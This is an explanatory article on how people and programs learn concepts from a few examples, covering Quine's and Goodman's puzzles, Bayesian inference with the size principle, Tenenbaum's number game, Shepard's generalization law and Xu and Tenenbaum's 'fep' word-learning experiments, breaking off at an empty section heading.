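# How people and machines learn concepts from a few ambiguous examples

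## Why a few examples never settle a concept

Concept learning means working out from examples which things a word or category covers. Psychologists study it in children and adults, and computer scientists study it in programs that must label new items after seeing a few labelled ones. The central difficulty, which philosophers have long discussed, is that any small set of examples fits many concepts. People still usually arrive at the concept the speaker had in mind, and researchers disagree about how they do it.

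A child learning English hears an adult say "dog" as Max, a Dalmatian, runs past. *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*, a 2007 psychology paper by Xu and Tenenbaum, lists what the word could mean as far as the child can tell. It could mean all dogs, all Dalmatians, all mammals, all animals, Max alone, spotted things or running things. Odder candidates also fit, including the front half of a dog, undetached dog parts, every dog except Labradors, and every dog plus the Lone Ranger's horse.

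Children cope with this well. In a 1978 experiment by Susan Carey and Elsa Bartlett, an adult pointed children towards two trays, one blue and one olive green, and asked for "the chromium tray, not the blue one". Many worked out from one or two requests that "chromium" meant the olive colour, and about half of them still remembered the pairing roughly five weeks later. The adult in that study supplied a contrast by naming the blue tray, but most of the time nobody tells a child what a word does not mean.

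A *concept* divides things into those it applies to and those it does not, and its *extension* is the set of things it applies to. Two concepts can have the same extension. For example, if every nickel with an Indian's head on one side has a buffalo on the other, "Indian nickel" and "buffalo nickel" apply to the same coins but identify them by different features. A *hypothesis* is one candidate for the concept being learned. Formal work mostly treats a hypothesis as a set of objects, ignoring differences between concepts with the same extension. The *hypothesis space* is the set of all candidates a learner can consider. An *inductive bias*, a neutral term here, is whatever makes a learner prefer one hypothesis over others that fit the data equally well.

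### Quine's rabbit and Goodman's emeralds

In 1960 the philosopher W. V. Quine imagined a linguist among people whose language no outsider has ever translated. A rabbit runs by, a local speaker says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "Rabbit" as a first guess. He can test some of the alternatives by experiment. "Gavagai" might mean "animal" or "white", so he says the word when other animals or other white things are present and watches whether the speaker agrees, though he first has to guess which words mean yes and no. Suppose he continues until he knows every circumstance that would prompt the speaker to agree or disagree, and these match the circumstances for "Rabbit" exactly.

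Quine argued that the linguist would still not know what "gavagai" refers to. It could refer to rabbits, brief temporal stages of rabbits, undetached rabbit parts, the single scattered object made up of all the world's rabbits, or the universal, rabbithood. Wherever one of these is present, so are the others, so pointing cannot distinguish them. The linguist would have to ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, or how many gavagais there are, but to ask he must already have translated "same" and the plural. Quine claimed that the linguist could translate those words differently to suit whichever reading he had chosen, and that each complete set of translations would fit everything the speaker agrees to or rejects.

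That last step is the contestable one, but the child's problem does not depend on it. Quine granted that in practice a real linguist would try the word in a couple more situations and then settle on "Rabbit", because he expects people in rabbit country to have a short word for rabbits and no short word for rabbit stages. The linguist brings that expectation with him, and it is in effect an inductive bias.

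Nelson Goodman's puzzle from the 1950s is about prediction rather than reference. Everybody agrees which objects are under discussion and what colour the examined ones are, and the question is what colour to expect the next one to be. Goodman called an object "grue" if someone examines it before a certain date *t* and it is green, or if nobody examines it before *t* and it is blue. An object doesn't have to change colour to be grue. Suppose that *t* is tomorrow and that every emerald examined so far has been green. Then every one of them has also been grue. If those emeralds are evidence that all emeralds are green, they are equally evidence that all emeralds are grue, which would mean that any emerald first examined after tomorrow will be blue.

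The date in the definition of "grue" is not enough to rule the concept out, because whether a definition needs a date depends on which words the speaker starts with. Goodman showed this by defining a partner word, "bleen", which covers blue things examined before *t* and green things not examined by then. Someone who grew up speaking of grue and bleen would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before *t*, and otherwise bleen", and could make the same objection to English. Goodman asked which regularities people may "project", meaning carry over from examined cases to unexamined ones. His own answer appealed to past use, since people have projected "green" many times and "grue" never. Whether or not that justifies preferring "green", it is a fact about learners' habits that they could not discover by examining any number of emeralds.

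Quine's problem is what a word refers to when everyone agrees about when to use it, while Goodman's is which pattern among agreed objects extends to new ones. More observation doesn't solve either problem. Waiting until after *t* refutes that particular "grue", but a version with a later date fits the larger body of evidence just as well. Xu and Tenenbaum's list of possible meanings for the child includes such a case, in which "dog" means things that are dogs if first observed before next Monday and cats if first observed after that.

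### A proof by counting

There are too many concepts like "grue" for a learner to set aside one at a time. Suppose the question of reference is settled and the world contains *n* objects. Each object is either in the extension of the new word or out of it, so there are 2 × 2 × … × 2, or $2^n$, possible extensions. For 20 objects, that is 1,048,576.

After the learner sees *k* objects to which the word applies, $2^{n-k}$ candidate sets remain, because each of the other objects can still be in or out. Adding or removing an unseen object *x* leaves all *k* examples in the set, so the candidates form pairs that differ only in whether they include *x*. Exactly half of the candidates, $2^{n-k-1}$ of them, therefore include *x*.

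One can check this by hand with five objects: Max, a second Dalmatian, a Labrador, a cat and a teapot. They form 32 possible sets, 16 of which contain Max. Of those 16, eight include the second Dalmatian and eight include the teapot, so a learner who gives every set equal weight is exactly as ready to call the teapot a dog as to call the other Dalmatian one. Adding the Labrador as a second example leaves eight sets, four of which include the teapot. Negative examples do no better, because each label, positive or negative, halves the number of remaining sets, and every unlabelled object is still in exactly half of them. Once four objects have labels, two sets remain, one with the fifth object and one without it, so the four labels have taught the learner nothing about the fifth.

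Any sensible learner would treat the teapot and the Dalmatian differently, because Max looks like the Dalmatian and not the teapot. But Max and the teapot also have things in common, since both may be white and both may belong to the same family. A learner who gives more weight to shape and barking than to ownership is applying a preference it held before it saw the examples.

The computer scientist Tom Mitchell made the general point in a 1980 paper on why learning programs need biases. He defined a bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from strict consistency with the examples, as quoted in Gordon and DesJardins's survey of how programs can select biases. His argument doesn't depend on facts about human minds, so it applies equally to a child, a linguist and a piece of software.

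A learner can break the even split in two ways, either by leaving most of the sets out of its hypothesis space or by keeping them and favouring some over others. Neither guarantees a correct answer. If the hypothesis space lacks the intended concept, the learner will not find it however many examples it sees. A fixed preference, such as one for sets that contain teapots, would also break the split but could favour the wrong answer.

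### Learning by elimination

In an early family of psychological theories, called *hypothesis elimination*, the learner starts with a limited set of candidate concepts, assumes that exactly one is right, and rules out every candidate that an example contradicts until only one is left. Xu and Tenenbaum trace the idea to work by Jerome Bruner, Jacqueline Goodnow and George Austin in 1956 and, in machine learning, to a 1982 paper by Mitchell.

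Bruner and his colleagues used 81 cards with figures that varied in shape, colour, number and the number of borders around them, with three possibilities for each. The concept to find was a combination of these features, such as "red crosses". In such a concept, each of the four features either has one of its three values or does not matter, which gives $4^4 = 256$ combinations, or 255 without the trivial one that covers every card.

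One card that belongs to the concept cuts the 255 possible concepts down to 15, because each attribute must now either match that card or be irrelevant. The player can then ask about a card that differs from the first only in colour. If the new card also belongs, colour is irrelevant; otherwise, colour is part of the concept. The player needs at most four such questions to identify the concept.

The procedure works because the players had to consider only 255 of the $2^{81}$ (roughly 2.4 × 10²⁴) subsets of the 81 cards, and because they could ask about any card and be told if it did not fit the concept. A child who has just heard "dog" has no such short list and, as Xu and Tenenbaum stress, no systematic evidence of how people do *not* use the word.

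Without negative examples, a learner can't rule out hypotheses that are too broad. A positive example rules out only the hypotheses that exclude it, and a hypothesis that contains the whole intended concept and more includes every example anyone could truthfully give. If a child is learning the word "dog", a Labrador rules out "Dalmatians" and "spotted things", but no dog can rule out "mammals" or "animals". The problem is worse if the word is "Dalmatian", because a hundred Dalmatians leave "Dalmatians", "dogs", "mammals" and "animals" all possible, just as the first one did. Since elimination only rules hypotheses in or out, it gives the learner no reason to prefer any of the four.

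One remedy is to give the learner more knowledge at the start. The psychologist Ellen Markman proposed in 1989 that children assume a new noun refers to a whole object (the *whole-object constraint*) and to a class in a taxonomy, such as a natural kind (the *taxonomic constraint*). Experiments from the same decade fit the proposal: three-year-olds who learned the made-up word "fep" for a German shepherd preferred to extend it to a poodle rather than a bone, and in another study children of that age took a new word to name an object rather than a conspicuous part of it. The whole-object constraint rules out undetached dog parts, and the taxonomic constraint rules out spotted things, running things, and candidates such as all dogs plus one horse. Together they rule out nearly every bizarre candidate on the list, but Dalmatians, dogs, mammals and animals all remain.

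Markman therefore suggested a further assumption, that new nouns name categories at the *basic level*. These are mid-sized categories such as dogs, rather than narrower ones such as Dalmatians or broader ones such as animals. Under this assumption, each object belongs to only one nameable category, so a single example is enough. But a learner who held firmly to it could not learn "Dalmatian" or "animal", or "wood" when someone says it of a table. Psychologists also dispute whether children have this preference at all. Xu and Tenenbaum thought such biases should be soft, so that examples could override them. They added that nobody had given a precise account of how several soft biases should combine with one another and with the examples.

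### Three questions about background knowledge

*How to Grow a Mind*, a review article in *Science* by Tenenbaum, Kemp and colleagues (2011), describes more generally what is missing. It starts from the conclusion of the counting argument, that if the mind goes beyond the data, some other source of information must make up the difference. In the article's account, that source is abstract background knowledge, which psychologists and linguists call "constraints", machine-learning researchers call "inductive bias" and statisticians call "priors".

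In their account, modellers had long had to choose between two unattractive kinds of model. Connectionist models, which are networks of simple units joined by adjustable weights, learned gradually and statistically but stored knowledge with very little structure. Nativist models, in which much of the knowledge is treated as inborn, had rich symbolic structure but learned only by hypothesis elimination, ruling out hypotheses that logically conflicted with the data.

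The subject can be divided into three questions. The first is how abstract knowledge guides learning and inference when data are sparse. One answer is that knowledge rules out candidate concepts, but elimination alone can't choose among the nested categories that include Max. The second is what forms the knowledge takes in different domains and tasks. Nobody could hold a separate preference for each of the roughly one million subsets of 20 objects, let alone for the subsets of everything a child might meet, so the knowledge must have a more compact form.

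The third question is how learners acquire the knowledge, and the counting argument applies here too. A child who discovers from experience that nouns tend to name kinds of thing has generalized from a limited number of nouns, and needed some bias to do so. Some bias therefore has to be in place before any learning starts. Nativists and connectionists have disagreed about how strong and how specific it must be.

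## How prior and likelihood together pick out one concept

Hypothesis elimination can only keep or discard a candidate, so even a hundred Dalmatians give it no way to favor "Dalmatians" over "animals". In the Bayesian account, the learner instead has a degree of belief in each hypothesis. The *prior*, $P(h)$, is how probable the learner considers hypothesis *h* before seeing any examples. The *likelihood*, $P(d \mid h)$, is how probable the examples *d* would be if *h* were true. Bayes' rule combines the two into the *posterior*, $P(h \mid d)$, which is the probability of *h* given the examples.

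The rule tells the learner to multiply each hypothesis's prior by its likelihood, and then to divide each product by the sum of all the products so that the posteriors add up to 1. In symbols,

$$P(h \mid d) = \frac{P(d \mid h)\,P(h)}{\sum_{h' \in H} P(d \mid h')\,P(h')}$$

where *H* is the hypothesis space and *h′* runs through every hypothesis in it. This follows from the definition of conditional probability. The product $P(d \mid h)\,P(h)$ is the probability that *h* is true and the examples appear, and the posterior is that hypothesis's share of all the ways the examples could have come about.

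Elimination is a special case in which the likelihood is 1 for every hypothesis that fits the examples and 0 for the others. The remaining hypotheses keep the relative probabilities they had in the prior. Positive examples can change those relative probabilities only if the likelihood differs among the hypotheses that fit.

Tenenbaum and colleagues introduce Bayes' rule with a medical case. John is coughing, and the candidate explanations are a cold, lung disease and heartburn. Colds and lung disease both cause coughing, so both have a higher likelihood than heartburn. Colds and heartburn are both common, so both have a higher prior than lung disease. Only a cold has both a high likelihood and a high prior. Tenenbaum and colleagues apply the rule to inferences that the mind makes quickly and well, and they count learning a word among them. They do not claim that people can carry out every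 Bayesian calculation, and they grant that people are often badly wrong when they reason consciously with numerical probabilities.

### Three horses and no Clydesdale

Suppose a child hears the word "horse" applied to three horses of different kinds, none of them a Clydesdale (a heavy draught breed). The word might mean all horses (*h1*), all horses except Clydesdales (*h2*) or all animals (*h3*). All three hypotheses fit the examples, but the 2011 article argues for "all horses".

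1. The three examples are a random sample of the things the word applies to.
2. Three random animals would probably include something other than a horse, whereas three random members of *h1* or *h2* are bound to be horses. The likelihood therefore favours *h1* and *h2* over *h3*.
3. Common words tend to name coherent, distinctive categories. Horses and animals are categories of that sort, and horses-except-Clydesdales is not. The prior therefore favours *h1* and *h3* over *h2*.
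4. A learner should believe each hypothesis in proportion to its prior times its likelihood.

Only "all horses" scores well on both prior and likelihood, so the child should settle on it. If the word meant "animal", three horses in a row would be what the article calls a *suspicious coincidence*, because three animals picked at random would probably not all be horses.

The random sampling in the first premise is what turns the size of a concept into evidence. Write |*h*| for the number of things in a hypothesis's extension. If a speaker picks one of them at random, each has probability 1/|*h*|. Independent picks multiply, so the probability of a particular series of *n* examples *X* is

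$$P(X \mid h) = \left(\frac{1}{|h|}\right)^{n}$$

if every example belongs to *h*, and 0 if any example does not. This gives the *size principle*: among hypotheses that contain all the examples, smaller ones gain probability over larger ones, and their advantage grows exponentially with the number of examples. If one concept is five times as large as another, a single example favours the smaller by 5 to 1, two examples by 25 to 1 and three by 125 to 1.

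Psychologists call the assumption behind the formula *strong sampling*. Under the alternative, *weak sampling*, someone picks items without regard to the concept and then labels them. The likelihood is then the same for every hypothesis that fits, so the size principle no longer applies. A later section covers what people do when the examples clearly were not drawn at random.

The article gives no numbers for its horse example, but invented ones show how prior and likelihood combine. Suppose the child's world contains 100 animals, including 20 horses, two of which are Clydesdales. Suppose also that the child assigns a prior of 0.495 each to "all horses" and "all animals", and 0.01 to "all horses except Clydesdales".

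| Hypothesis | Size | Prior | Likelihood of three horses | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *h1*, all horses | 20 | 0.495 | 1 in 8,000 | 0.966 |
| *h2*, all horses except Clydesdales | 18 | 0.01 | 1 in 5,832 | 0.027 |
| *h3*, all animals | 100 | 0.495 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.008 |

The child needs both the prior and the likelihood to single out "all horses". With equal priors, "all horses except Clydesdales" beats "all horses" by 0.58 to 0.42, because it is slightly smaller. With weak sampling, the posteriors equal the priors, and "all horses" ties with "all animals" however many horses the child sees.

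The size principle slightly favours "all horses except Clydesdales", so enough examples will overcome its low prior. Each further horse that is not a Clydesdale multiplies the odds in its favour by 20/18, or about 1.11. The concept starts at a disadvantage of 49.5 to 1, so it overtakes "all horses" at the 38th example, if the child can meet the same horse more than once.

That conclusion is reasonable if the sample is random. If the word covers all horses and one horse in ten is a Clydesdale, the chance of seeing three horses without a Clydesdale is $0.9^3$, or 73%, so their absence is very weak evidence that the word excludes them. But a learner would see 38 in a row without one only about 1.8% of the time, so their absence is then real evidence. A single Clydesdale labelled "horse" would also reduce the rival's probability to zero. The conclusion is not reasonable if the sample isn't random.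 For example, if nobody in the district keeps Clydesdales, their absence is due to the local farms and is no evidence about the word's meaning.

The table understates how much the prior must do, because it includes only one concept with an exception. Once the child has seen three of the 20 horses, $2^{17}$, or 131,072, sets of horses contain those three, and all of them except the full set of 20 have a higher likelihood than "all horses". The likelihood of the set containing only the three examples is about 300 times that of "all horses". The child cannot give each of these sets a prior of 0.01, since the total would far exceed 1. The child needs some general preference that gives all of the smaller sets low priors.

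In *Bayesian Models of Inductive Generalization*, Sanjana and Tenenbaum described each hypothesis about kinds of animal as a union of natural clusters, such as primates or rodents, and lowered its prior by a constant factor for every extra cluster. A learner can always cover the examples with one large cluster, or with several tiny ones that together form a very small set. The prior penalizes the extra clusters, the likelihood penalizes the oversized cluster, and the posterior favours a compromise. Statisticians call this trade-off a Bayesian Occam's razor.

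### The number game

The size principle is hard to test exactly on words, because nobody knows how many things a child believes are horses. In *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, Tenenbaum used numbers instead, because adults know a lot about them and the experimenter can count how many fit each concept. In his *number game*, a short computer program accepts or rejects each whole number up to 100 according to a simple concept, such as "odd", "between 30 and 45" or "a power of 3". The player sees one or a few numbers chosen at random from those the program accepts, then judges which others it would accept.

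Suppose the examples are 16, 8, 2 and 64. Most people think of powers of two, although every example is also an even number. Between 1 and 100 there are six powers of two (2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64) and 50 even numbers. The likelihood of the four examples is therefore $1/6^4$, or 1 in 1,296, under "powers of two", and $1/50^4$, or 1 in 6,250,000, under "even numbers". The ratio is about 4,800 to 1, up from about 8 to 1 after the single example 16. If the program accepted every even number, four powers of two in a row would be a suspicious coincidence.

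In *Bayesian concept learning*, a textbook chapter that summarizes Tenenbaum's doctoral thesis, Murphy (2006) points out that "powers of two except 32" has a higher likelihood than "powers of two". It contains only five numbers, so its likelihood is 1 in 625, about twice as high. "Powers of two" wins only because the contrived concept has a low prior.

Tenenbaum's model leaves "powers of two except 32" out of its hypothesis space, which, as Murphy notes, is not sharply different from giving it a prior of zero. The success of "powers of two" therefore depends partly on a decision the modeller made in advance, much as the players in Bruner's card game depended on a short list of allowed concepts. The size principle explains why people reject broader alternatives, but it favours the narrow, gerrymandered ones that people also reject.

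### Averaging over hypotheses

A player who has seen only the number 16 can't name the concept with any confidence, yet still has to judge whether the program would accept 32 or 17. In the Bayesian account the player does not pick one hypothesis and follow it. The player lets every hypothesis vote on the new number, with its posterior as the weight of its vote. The probability that a new item *y* belongs to the concept *C* is the total posterior of the hypotheses that contain *y*:

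$$P(y \in C \mid X) = \sum_{h \,\ni\, y} P(h \mid X)$$

This step, *hypothesis averaging*, determines whether a learner seems to follow a rule or to judge by similarity. In a small made-up example, the player considers only four concepts, with equal priors: powers of two, even numbers, numbers from 11 to 20, and all numbers from 1 to 100. The table gives the resulting probability that the program accepts each of five new numbers.

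| New number | After 16 | After 16, 8, 2, 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.66 | more than 0.999 |
| 18 | 0.44 | less than 0.001 |
| 17 | 0.37 | less than 0.001 |
| 10 | 0.10 | less than 0.001 |
| 87 | 0.03 | less than 0.001 |

After one example, 16, the probabilities that other numbers belong to the concept are graded. The number 32 shares the most heavily weighted properties with 16, 18 is both even and nearby, 17 is only nearby, and 87 has almost nothing in common with it. Someone who saw only these judgements would say that the player was measuring similarity to 16. After four examples, "powers of two" holds nearly all the posterior probability, so the same calculation gives all-or-none answers, as if the player were following a rule.

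People's judgements sometimes follow a rule and sometimes follow similarity, and psychologists often suppose that the mind has a separate system for each. Tenenbaum argued that a single calculation can produce both, depending on how far the posterior has concentrated on one hypothesis. More examples do not always produce a rule. The numbers 16, 23, 19 and 20 share no simple mathematical property but fit 1,248 different intervals. The smallest, from 16 to 23, contains eight numbers, and the interval from 15 to 24 contains ten, so four examples favour the smaller by only about 2.4 to 1. Many overlapping intervals therefore keep a share of the posterior, and the judgements stay graded.

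### What the players did

Eight people took part in Tenenbaum's original experiment. On each trial they saw either one or four examples of a concept and rated the probability that each of 30 test numbers belonged to it. All the single-example trials came first, so that patterns in the four-example sets could not influence them.

After a single example, the players gave most numbers fairly similar ratings, with slightly higher ratings for numbers that resembled the example. Given 16, they rated 8 above both 9 and 6, and 17 above 87. Given 60, they rated 50 above 51, and 63 above 43. Shared arithmetical properties and closeness both mattered, since 50 has more such properties in common with 60 than 51 does, while 63 is closer to 60 than 43 is.

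The players' ratings after four examples followed one of two patterns. After 16, 8, 2 and 64, they rated nearly every test number close to 1 if it was a power of two and close to 0 if it wasn't. They did the same with multiples of ten after 60, 80, 10 and 30, although "multiples of five" also fits those examples. After 16, 23, 19 and 20, or after 60, 52, 57 and 55, the ratings fell gradually with distance from the examples. They dropped below 0.5 at about two or three beyond the largest or smallest example, which is roughly the usual gap between neighbouring examples in those sets.

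Tenenbaum modeled these ratings with 5,083 hypotheses. Of these, 5,050 were all the possible intervals of consecutive numbers, and the other 33 were mathematical properties such as odd, prime, square, multiples and powers of small numbers, and numbers that end in the same digit. He divided half of the prior equally among the mathematical properties and the other half among the intervals, with most weight on those of medium length. Because so few mathematical properties share their half, each is roughly 150 times as probable as an average interval before any example appears.

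The model's predictions matched the ratings closely, with an R² of 0.91, where 1 would be a perfect linear match. Tenenbaum compared it with two simpler models, each missing one of its main parts. The first, SIM, averages over hypotheses but ignores their sizes. It did well on single examples, but its predictions did not narrow after four, and its R² was 0.74. Murphy shows why with three hypotheses, "powers of two", "even numbers" and "numbers below 100". All of them fit 16, 8, 2 and 64, so without the size principle each keeps a third of the weight. The number 88 then gets a probability of two thirds and 87 gets one third, whereas players rated such numbers near zero.

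The other model, MIN, also uses the size principle, but it generalizes from only the smallest hypothesis in the space that fits the examples, without averaging. It did well when the examples pointed to a clear rule and badly otherwise, and its R² was 0.47. After the single example 16, the smallest hypothesis is "powers of four", so MIN excludes 8 and 17. When 8, 2 and 64 follow, its answer widens to "powers of two". People instead start by generalizing vaguely over many numbers and end by generalizing confidently over a few.

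This is good evidence that people's judgements move from similarity to rules in the way the theory requires. It is weaker evidence for the details, because the experiment had eight participants, the modeller chose the hypothesis space, and the prior depended on two adjustable numbers.

Eric Bigelow and Steven Piantadosi later collected a much larger public data set, with 255 sets of examples. Bazigaran and Sohn (2025) used it in *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* to repeat the test of removing one ingredient at a time. They measured how far each model's predictions diverged from people's answers on a scale from 0 to 1, where lower is better. The full model scored 0.36. Replacing averaging with a single best hypothesis raised the divergence to 0.60, so averaging matters. Removing the size principle lowered it slightly, to 0.33, which is awkward for an account that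 relies so heavily on that principle. The example sets contained at most four numbers, and some only one, so the size principle had little chance to compound. But that would more easily explain why removing it made little difference than why removing it improved the fit.

People can be reluctant to infer a rule, as one item in the same data shows. *CogGym* (2026), a collection of psychology experiments for comparing people with machines, reports that only 2 of 11 participants accepted 41 after seeing 15, 39 and 35, although all four numbers are odd. The size principle may be part of the reason, since the interval from 15 to 39 has half as many members as the odd numbers, so three examples favour it by 8 to 1. Tenenbaum's model also leaves a good deal unexplained. In *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models*, Lake, Jagadish and Jiang (2026) found that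 its predictions correlated 0.66 with people's answers on held-out sets, compared with 0.81 for a hybrid of a Bayesian model and a neural network.

Sanjana and Tenenbaum tested the size principle more directly, outside arithmetic. They told 24 people that they were training as vets, showed them animals with a new disease and asked how likely horses were to catch it. In one trial the only known case was a chimpanzee, and in another there were three chimpanzees. A learner who judges by similarity has no reason to rate horses differently in the two trials, because horses are equally similar to every chimpanzee. By the size principle, three random victims that are all chimpanzees suggest that the disease is limited to chimpanzees or primates. Similar pairs of trials used cows, mice, dolphins and elephants. For all five kinds of animal, people rated horses as less at risk after three examples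 than after one. The effect was fairly small, but its direction is hard to explain without something like the size principle.

### Shepard's law of generalization

Before the number game, Shepard (1987) had a theory of graded judgement after one example. In *Toward a Universal Law of Generalization for Psychological Science*, he proposed that one can place any set of stimuli in a *psychological space*, where the distance between two items reflects how different they are to the learner. The probability that a response learned for one item carries over to another then falls approximately exponentially with the distance *d* between them, as $e^{-kd}$ for some constant *k*. Shepard found this pattern for geometric shapes, speech sounds, Morse code signals and colours, and he found it for colours in both pigeons and people.

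Shepard also derived the curve from what a sensible learner would do. As *Connectionist Implementation of a Theory of Generalization* summarizes the derivation, the learner assumes that the example lies in a "consequential region", a part of the space whose members all share the important property, but doesn't know the region's location, size or shape. For example, the worms that are safe for a young robin to eat might form such a region in a space of worm colours.

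In one dimension the steps are short. Take a region of length *s* that covers the example. It could lie in many positions, and a fraction $1 - d/s$ of them also cover a point at distance *d*, as long as *d* is less than *s*. If the learner knew the length, generalization would fall in a straight line and reach zero at distance *s*. Since the learner does not know it, the prediction is an average of many such lines. Near the example every region counts, and the short ones fall steeply. Farther away only the long, shallow ones are left, so the average drops fast at first and then levels out. If the learner's beliefs about the length, after seeing the example, follow the distribution $p(s) = (s/\sigma^2)\,e^{-s/\sigma}$, the average is exactly exponential:

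$$\int_d^{\infty} \left(1 - \frac{d}{s}\right) \frac{s}{\sigma^2}\, e^{-s/\sigma}\, ds = e^{-d/\sigma}$$

Other beliefs about length produce somewhat different curves with the same general form. After one example, Tenenbaum's prior for intervals in the number game leads to the same distribution with σ = 10, except for effects at the ends of the number line and rounding to whole numbers.

Shepard's derivation is therefore hypothesis averaging, with regions of a space as the hypotheses. Marjieh, Jacoby and colleagues (2023), in *The Universal Law of Generalization Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli*, credit Tenenbaum and Griffiths (2001) with elaborating the idea in Bayesian models of cognition. In the Bayesian version, hypotheses need not be regions of a space, so a set such as "powers of two" can be included in the average in the same way as an interval. The Bayesian version also replaces Shepard's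 weak sampling with strong sampling. This makes little difference to the shape of the generalization curve when there is one example, but it matters a great deal when there are several, because under weak sampling neither the number of examples nor how tightly they cluster affects the relative weight of the regions that contain them all.

Murphy works through the case of several examples with healthy levels of substances in the blood, such as cholesterol. Suppose that *n* healthy patients have levels that span a range *r*, and that the doctor's prior for an interval of length *s* is proportional to 1/*s*. Averaging over all the intervals then gives a level at distance *d* beyond the range the probability

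$$\left(\frac{r}{r+d}\right)^{n-1}$$

of being healthy, when there are at least two examples. The formula predicts narrower generalization as examples accumulate within the same range, and wider generalization as they spread out. It also comes close to the number-game players' behaviour, although its prior differs from Tenenbaum's. The examples 60, 52, 57 and 55 span a range of 8, so a number two beyond them gets $(8/10)^3$, or 0.51, and a number three beyond gets 0.38. The players' ratings crossed 0.5 at about that distance. Eight examples in the same range would reduce the probability at a distance of two to 0.21.

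The hypothesis space still has to suit the task. Murphy gives the examples 1200, 1500, 900 and 1400. Someone told that they follow an arithmetical rule will think 400 is a likely further example and 1183 an unlikely one, while someone told that they are healthy cholesterol levels will think the opposite. The learner applies Bayes' rule to the same numbers in both tasks but starts with different priors.

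The evidence for Shepard's law has a gap. *The Generalized Universal Law of Generalization*, a mathematical paper that derives an exponential law without assuming a space of points, notes that Shepard's data concern how easily people confuse two items, which is different from how readily they extend a property from one to the other. To test directly how people extend properties, Marjieh and colleagues showed 2,406 people in the United States pairs of photographs of animals, fruits or vegetables, and asked how likely the second item was to contain a made-up enzyme if the first one did. They combined the 390,819 answers with 214,200 similarity ratings from earlier work.

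An exponential curve fitted the data with an average correlation of 0.96 after a correction for noise in the ratings, but a quadratic curve was almost indistinguishable from it over much of the range. Similarity and willingness to extend the enzyme also correlated imperfectly, at 0.71 for animals and only 0.36 for vegetables. In *Ad hoc conventions generalize to new referents* (2025), a study of how pairs of people name abstract tangram figures, a quadratic curve fitted better than an exponential one, and both fitted better than a straight line. The steep early drop that hypothesis averaging predicts is therefore better supported than the exact exponential form.

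## Experiments on word learning and suspicious coincidences

If people are sensitive to suspicious coincidences, they should apply a new word to fewer other dogs after hearing it used for three Dalmatians than after hearing it used for one. Xu and Tenenbaum found this narrowing in adults and young children. Other psychologists have since reproduced it, found the opposite effect, and failed to find it in some children. Part of the dispute turned out to be about the order in which experimenters show the pictures.

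### The "fep" experiments

Xu and Tenenbaum first tested 22 students at MIT and Stanford, who had to help Mr. Frog, a puppet who speaks a different language, pick out the objects he wanted. A computer showed one or three photographs with a made-up word such as "fep", and the students clicked on all the other feps in an array of 24 photographs.

The photographs came from three broad, or *superordinate*, categories: animals, vegetables and vehicles. Each included a basic-level category (dogs, peppers or trucks), which in turn included a narrow, or *subordinate*, category (Dalmatians, green peppers or yellow trucks). The array always contained matches at every level. For the animals, it had two more Dalmatians, two other dogs and four animals that were not dogs.

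Every student saw four kinds of example set:

- one example, such as a Dalmatian
- three from the same subordinate category, such as three Dalmatians
- three from the same basic-level category, such as a Dalmatian, a terrier and a mutt
- three from the same superordinate category, such as a Dalmatian, a toucan and a pig

The single-example trials came first, a detail that later proved important.

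Xu and Tenenbaum then played the game with 36 children aged between three and a half and five, using toys. Each child saw either single examples or sets of three. The children chose freely from all 24 toys, and their choices were noisy. They picked 31% of the basic-level matches after one example and 13% after three from the same subordinate category. Some may have been reluctant to pick more than a few toys, and some seemed unusually interested in the Dalmatians, which were merchandise from a popular animated film.

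A third experiment, also with 36 children, used terriers instead of Dalmatians. The experimenter held up ten of the toys one at a time and asked whether each was a fep. The table shows the percentage of matches that the students and these children accepted, averaged over animals, vegetables and vehicles. "Basic" matches are items such as other dogs, and "superordinate" matches are items such as other animals.

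| Examples | Adults, basic | Adults, superordinate | Children, basic | Children, superordinate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 76% | 9% | 40% | 17% |
| Three, same subordinate category | 16% | 1% | 6% | 0% |
| Three, same basic-level category | 91% | 4% | 75% | 8% |
| Three, same superordinate category | 91% | 87% | 88% | 62% |

A later summary of the adult data gives 9% instead of 16% for the second row, which would make the narrowing slightly larger. After three examples, people stopped accepting other kinds of dog but still accepted Dalmatians or terriers, so the extra examples did not make them more cautious in general. Adults accepted 96% of subordinate matches after one example and 95% after three, and children accepted 96% and 94%.

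We can roughly estimate how strongly people responded to the coincidence by treating the adults' 76% and 16% as their probabilities that the word covers all dogs rather than only Dalmatians. After two additional examples, the odds fell from about 3.2 to 1 in favour of "dogs" to about 5 to 1 against, a factor of nearly 17. Each additional example therefore had the effect expected if dogs were about four times as numerous as Dalmatians, or about three times for the children. Real dogs outnumber Dalmatians by far more than that, so people narrowed the word's meaning much less than someone who counted actual dogs would have.

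### Why elimination and association miss the effect

Elimination alone cannot explain why people narrow the word's meaning after three Dalmatians, because the second and third rule out nothing new. One fix is to have the learner always choose the smallest category that contains the examples, a rule called the *subset principle*. This matches adults' choices after three Dalmatians, but it predicts the same narrow meaning after one, when adults extended the word to most of the other dogs. A learner could use a basic-level preference for one example and the subset principle for three, but this would only restate the result as two rules.

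Elimination better explains the results with three different dogs. A terrier and a mutt rule out "Dalmatians", so a learner who had been unsure between "Dalmatians" and "dogs" should become more confident about "dogs". Adults' acceptance of other dogs rose from 76% to 91%, and children's from 40% to 75%. The rise is evidence against the idea that learners were certain of "dogs" from the start. It fits both the Bayesian account and a softer form of elimination, so only the narrowing distinguishes the two.

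Simple associative learning strengthens the link between a word and the features present when someone says it. Every Dalmatian has the features of dogs and those of Dalmatians, so both sets of features always accompany "fep", whether the learner sees one Dalmatian or three. Xu and Tenenbaum simulated such a network and two models that judge new objects by their similarity to the examples. All of them produced graded choices after one example, but none narrowed those choices properly after three.

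The third experiment also tested whether children were just counting how often they heard the word. In the single-example condition, the experimenter picked up the same toy three times and named it each time. In the three-example condition, she named each of three toys once. The children heard "fep" three times in both conditions, but they restricted it to the subordinate category only when it came with three different objects. The size principle predicts this result, because one pepper named three times is still one sample from the category. The children must also have kept track of individual objects, because the three toys looked almost the same.

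### A taxonomy from similarity ratings

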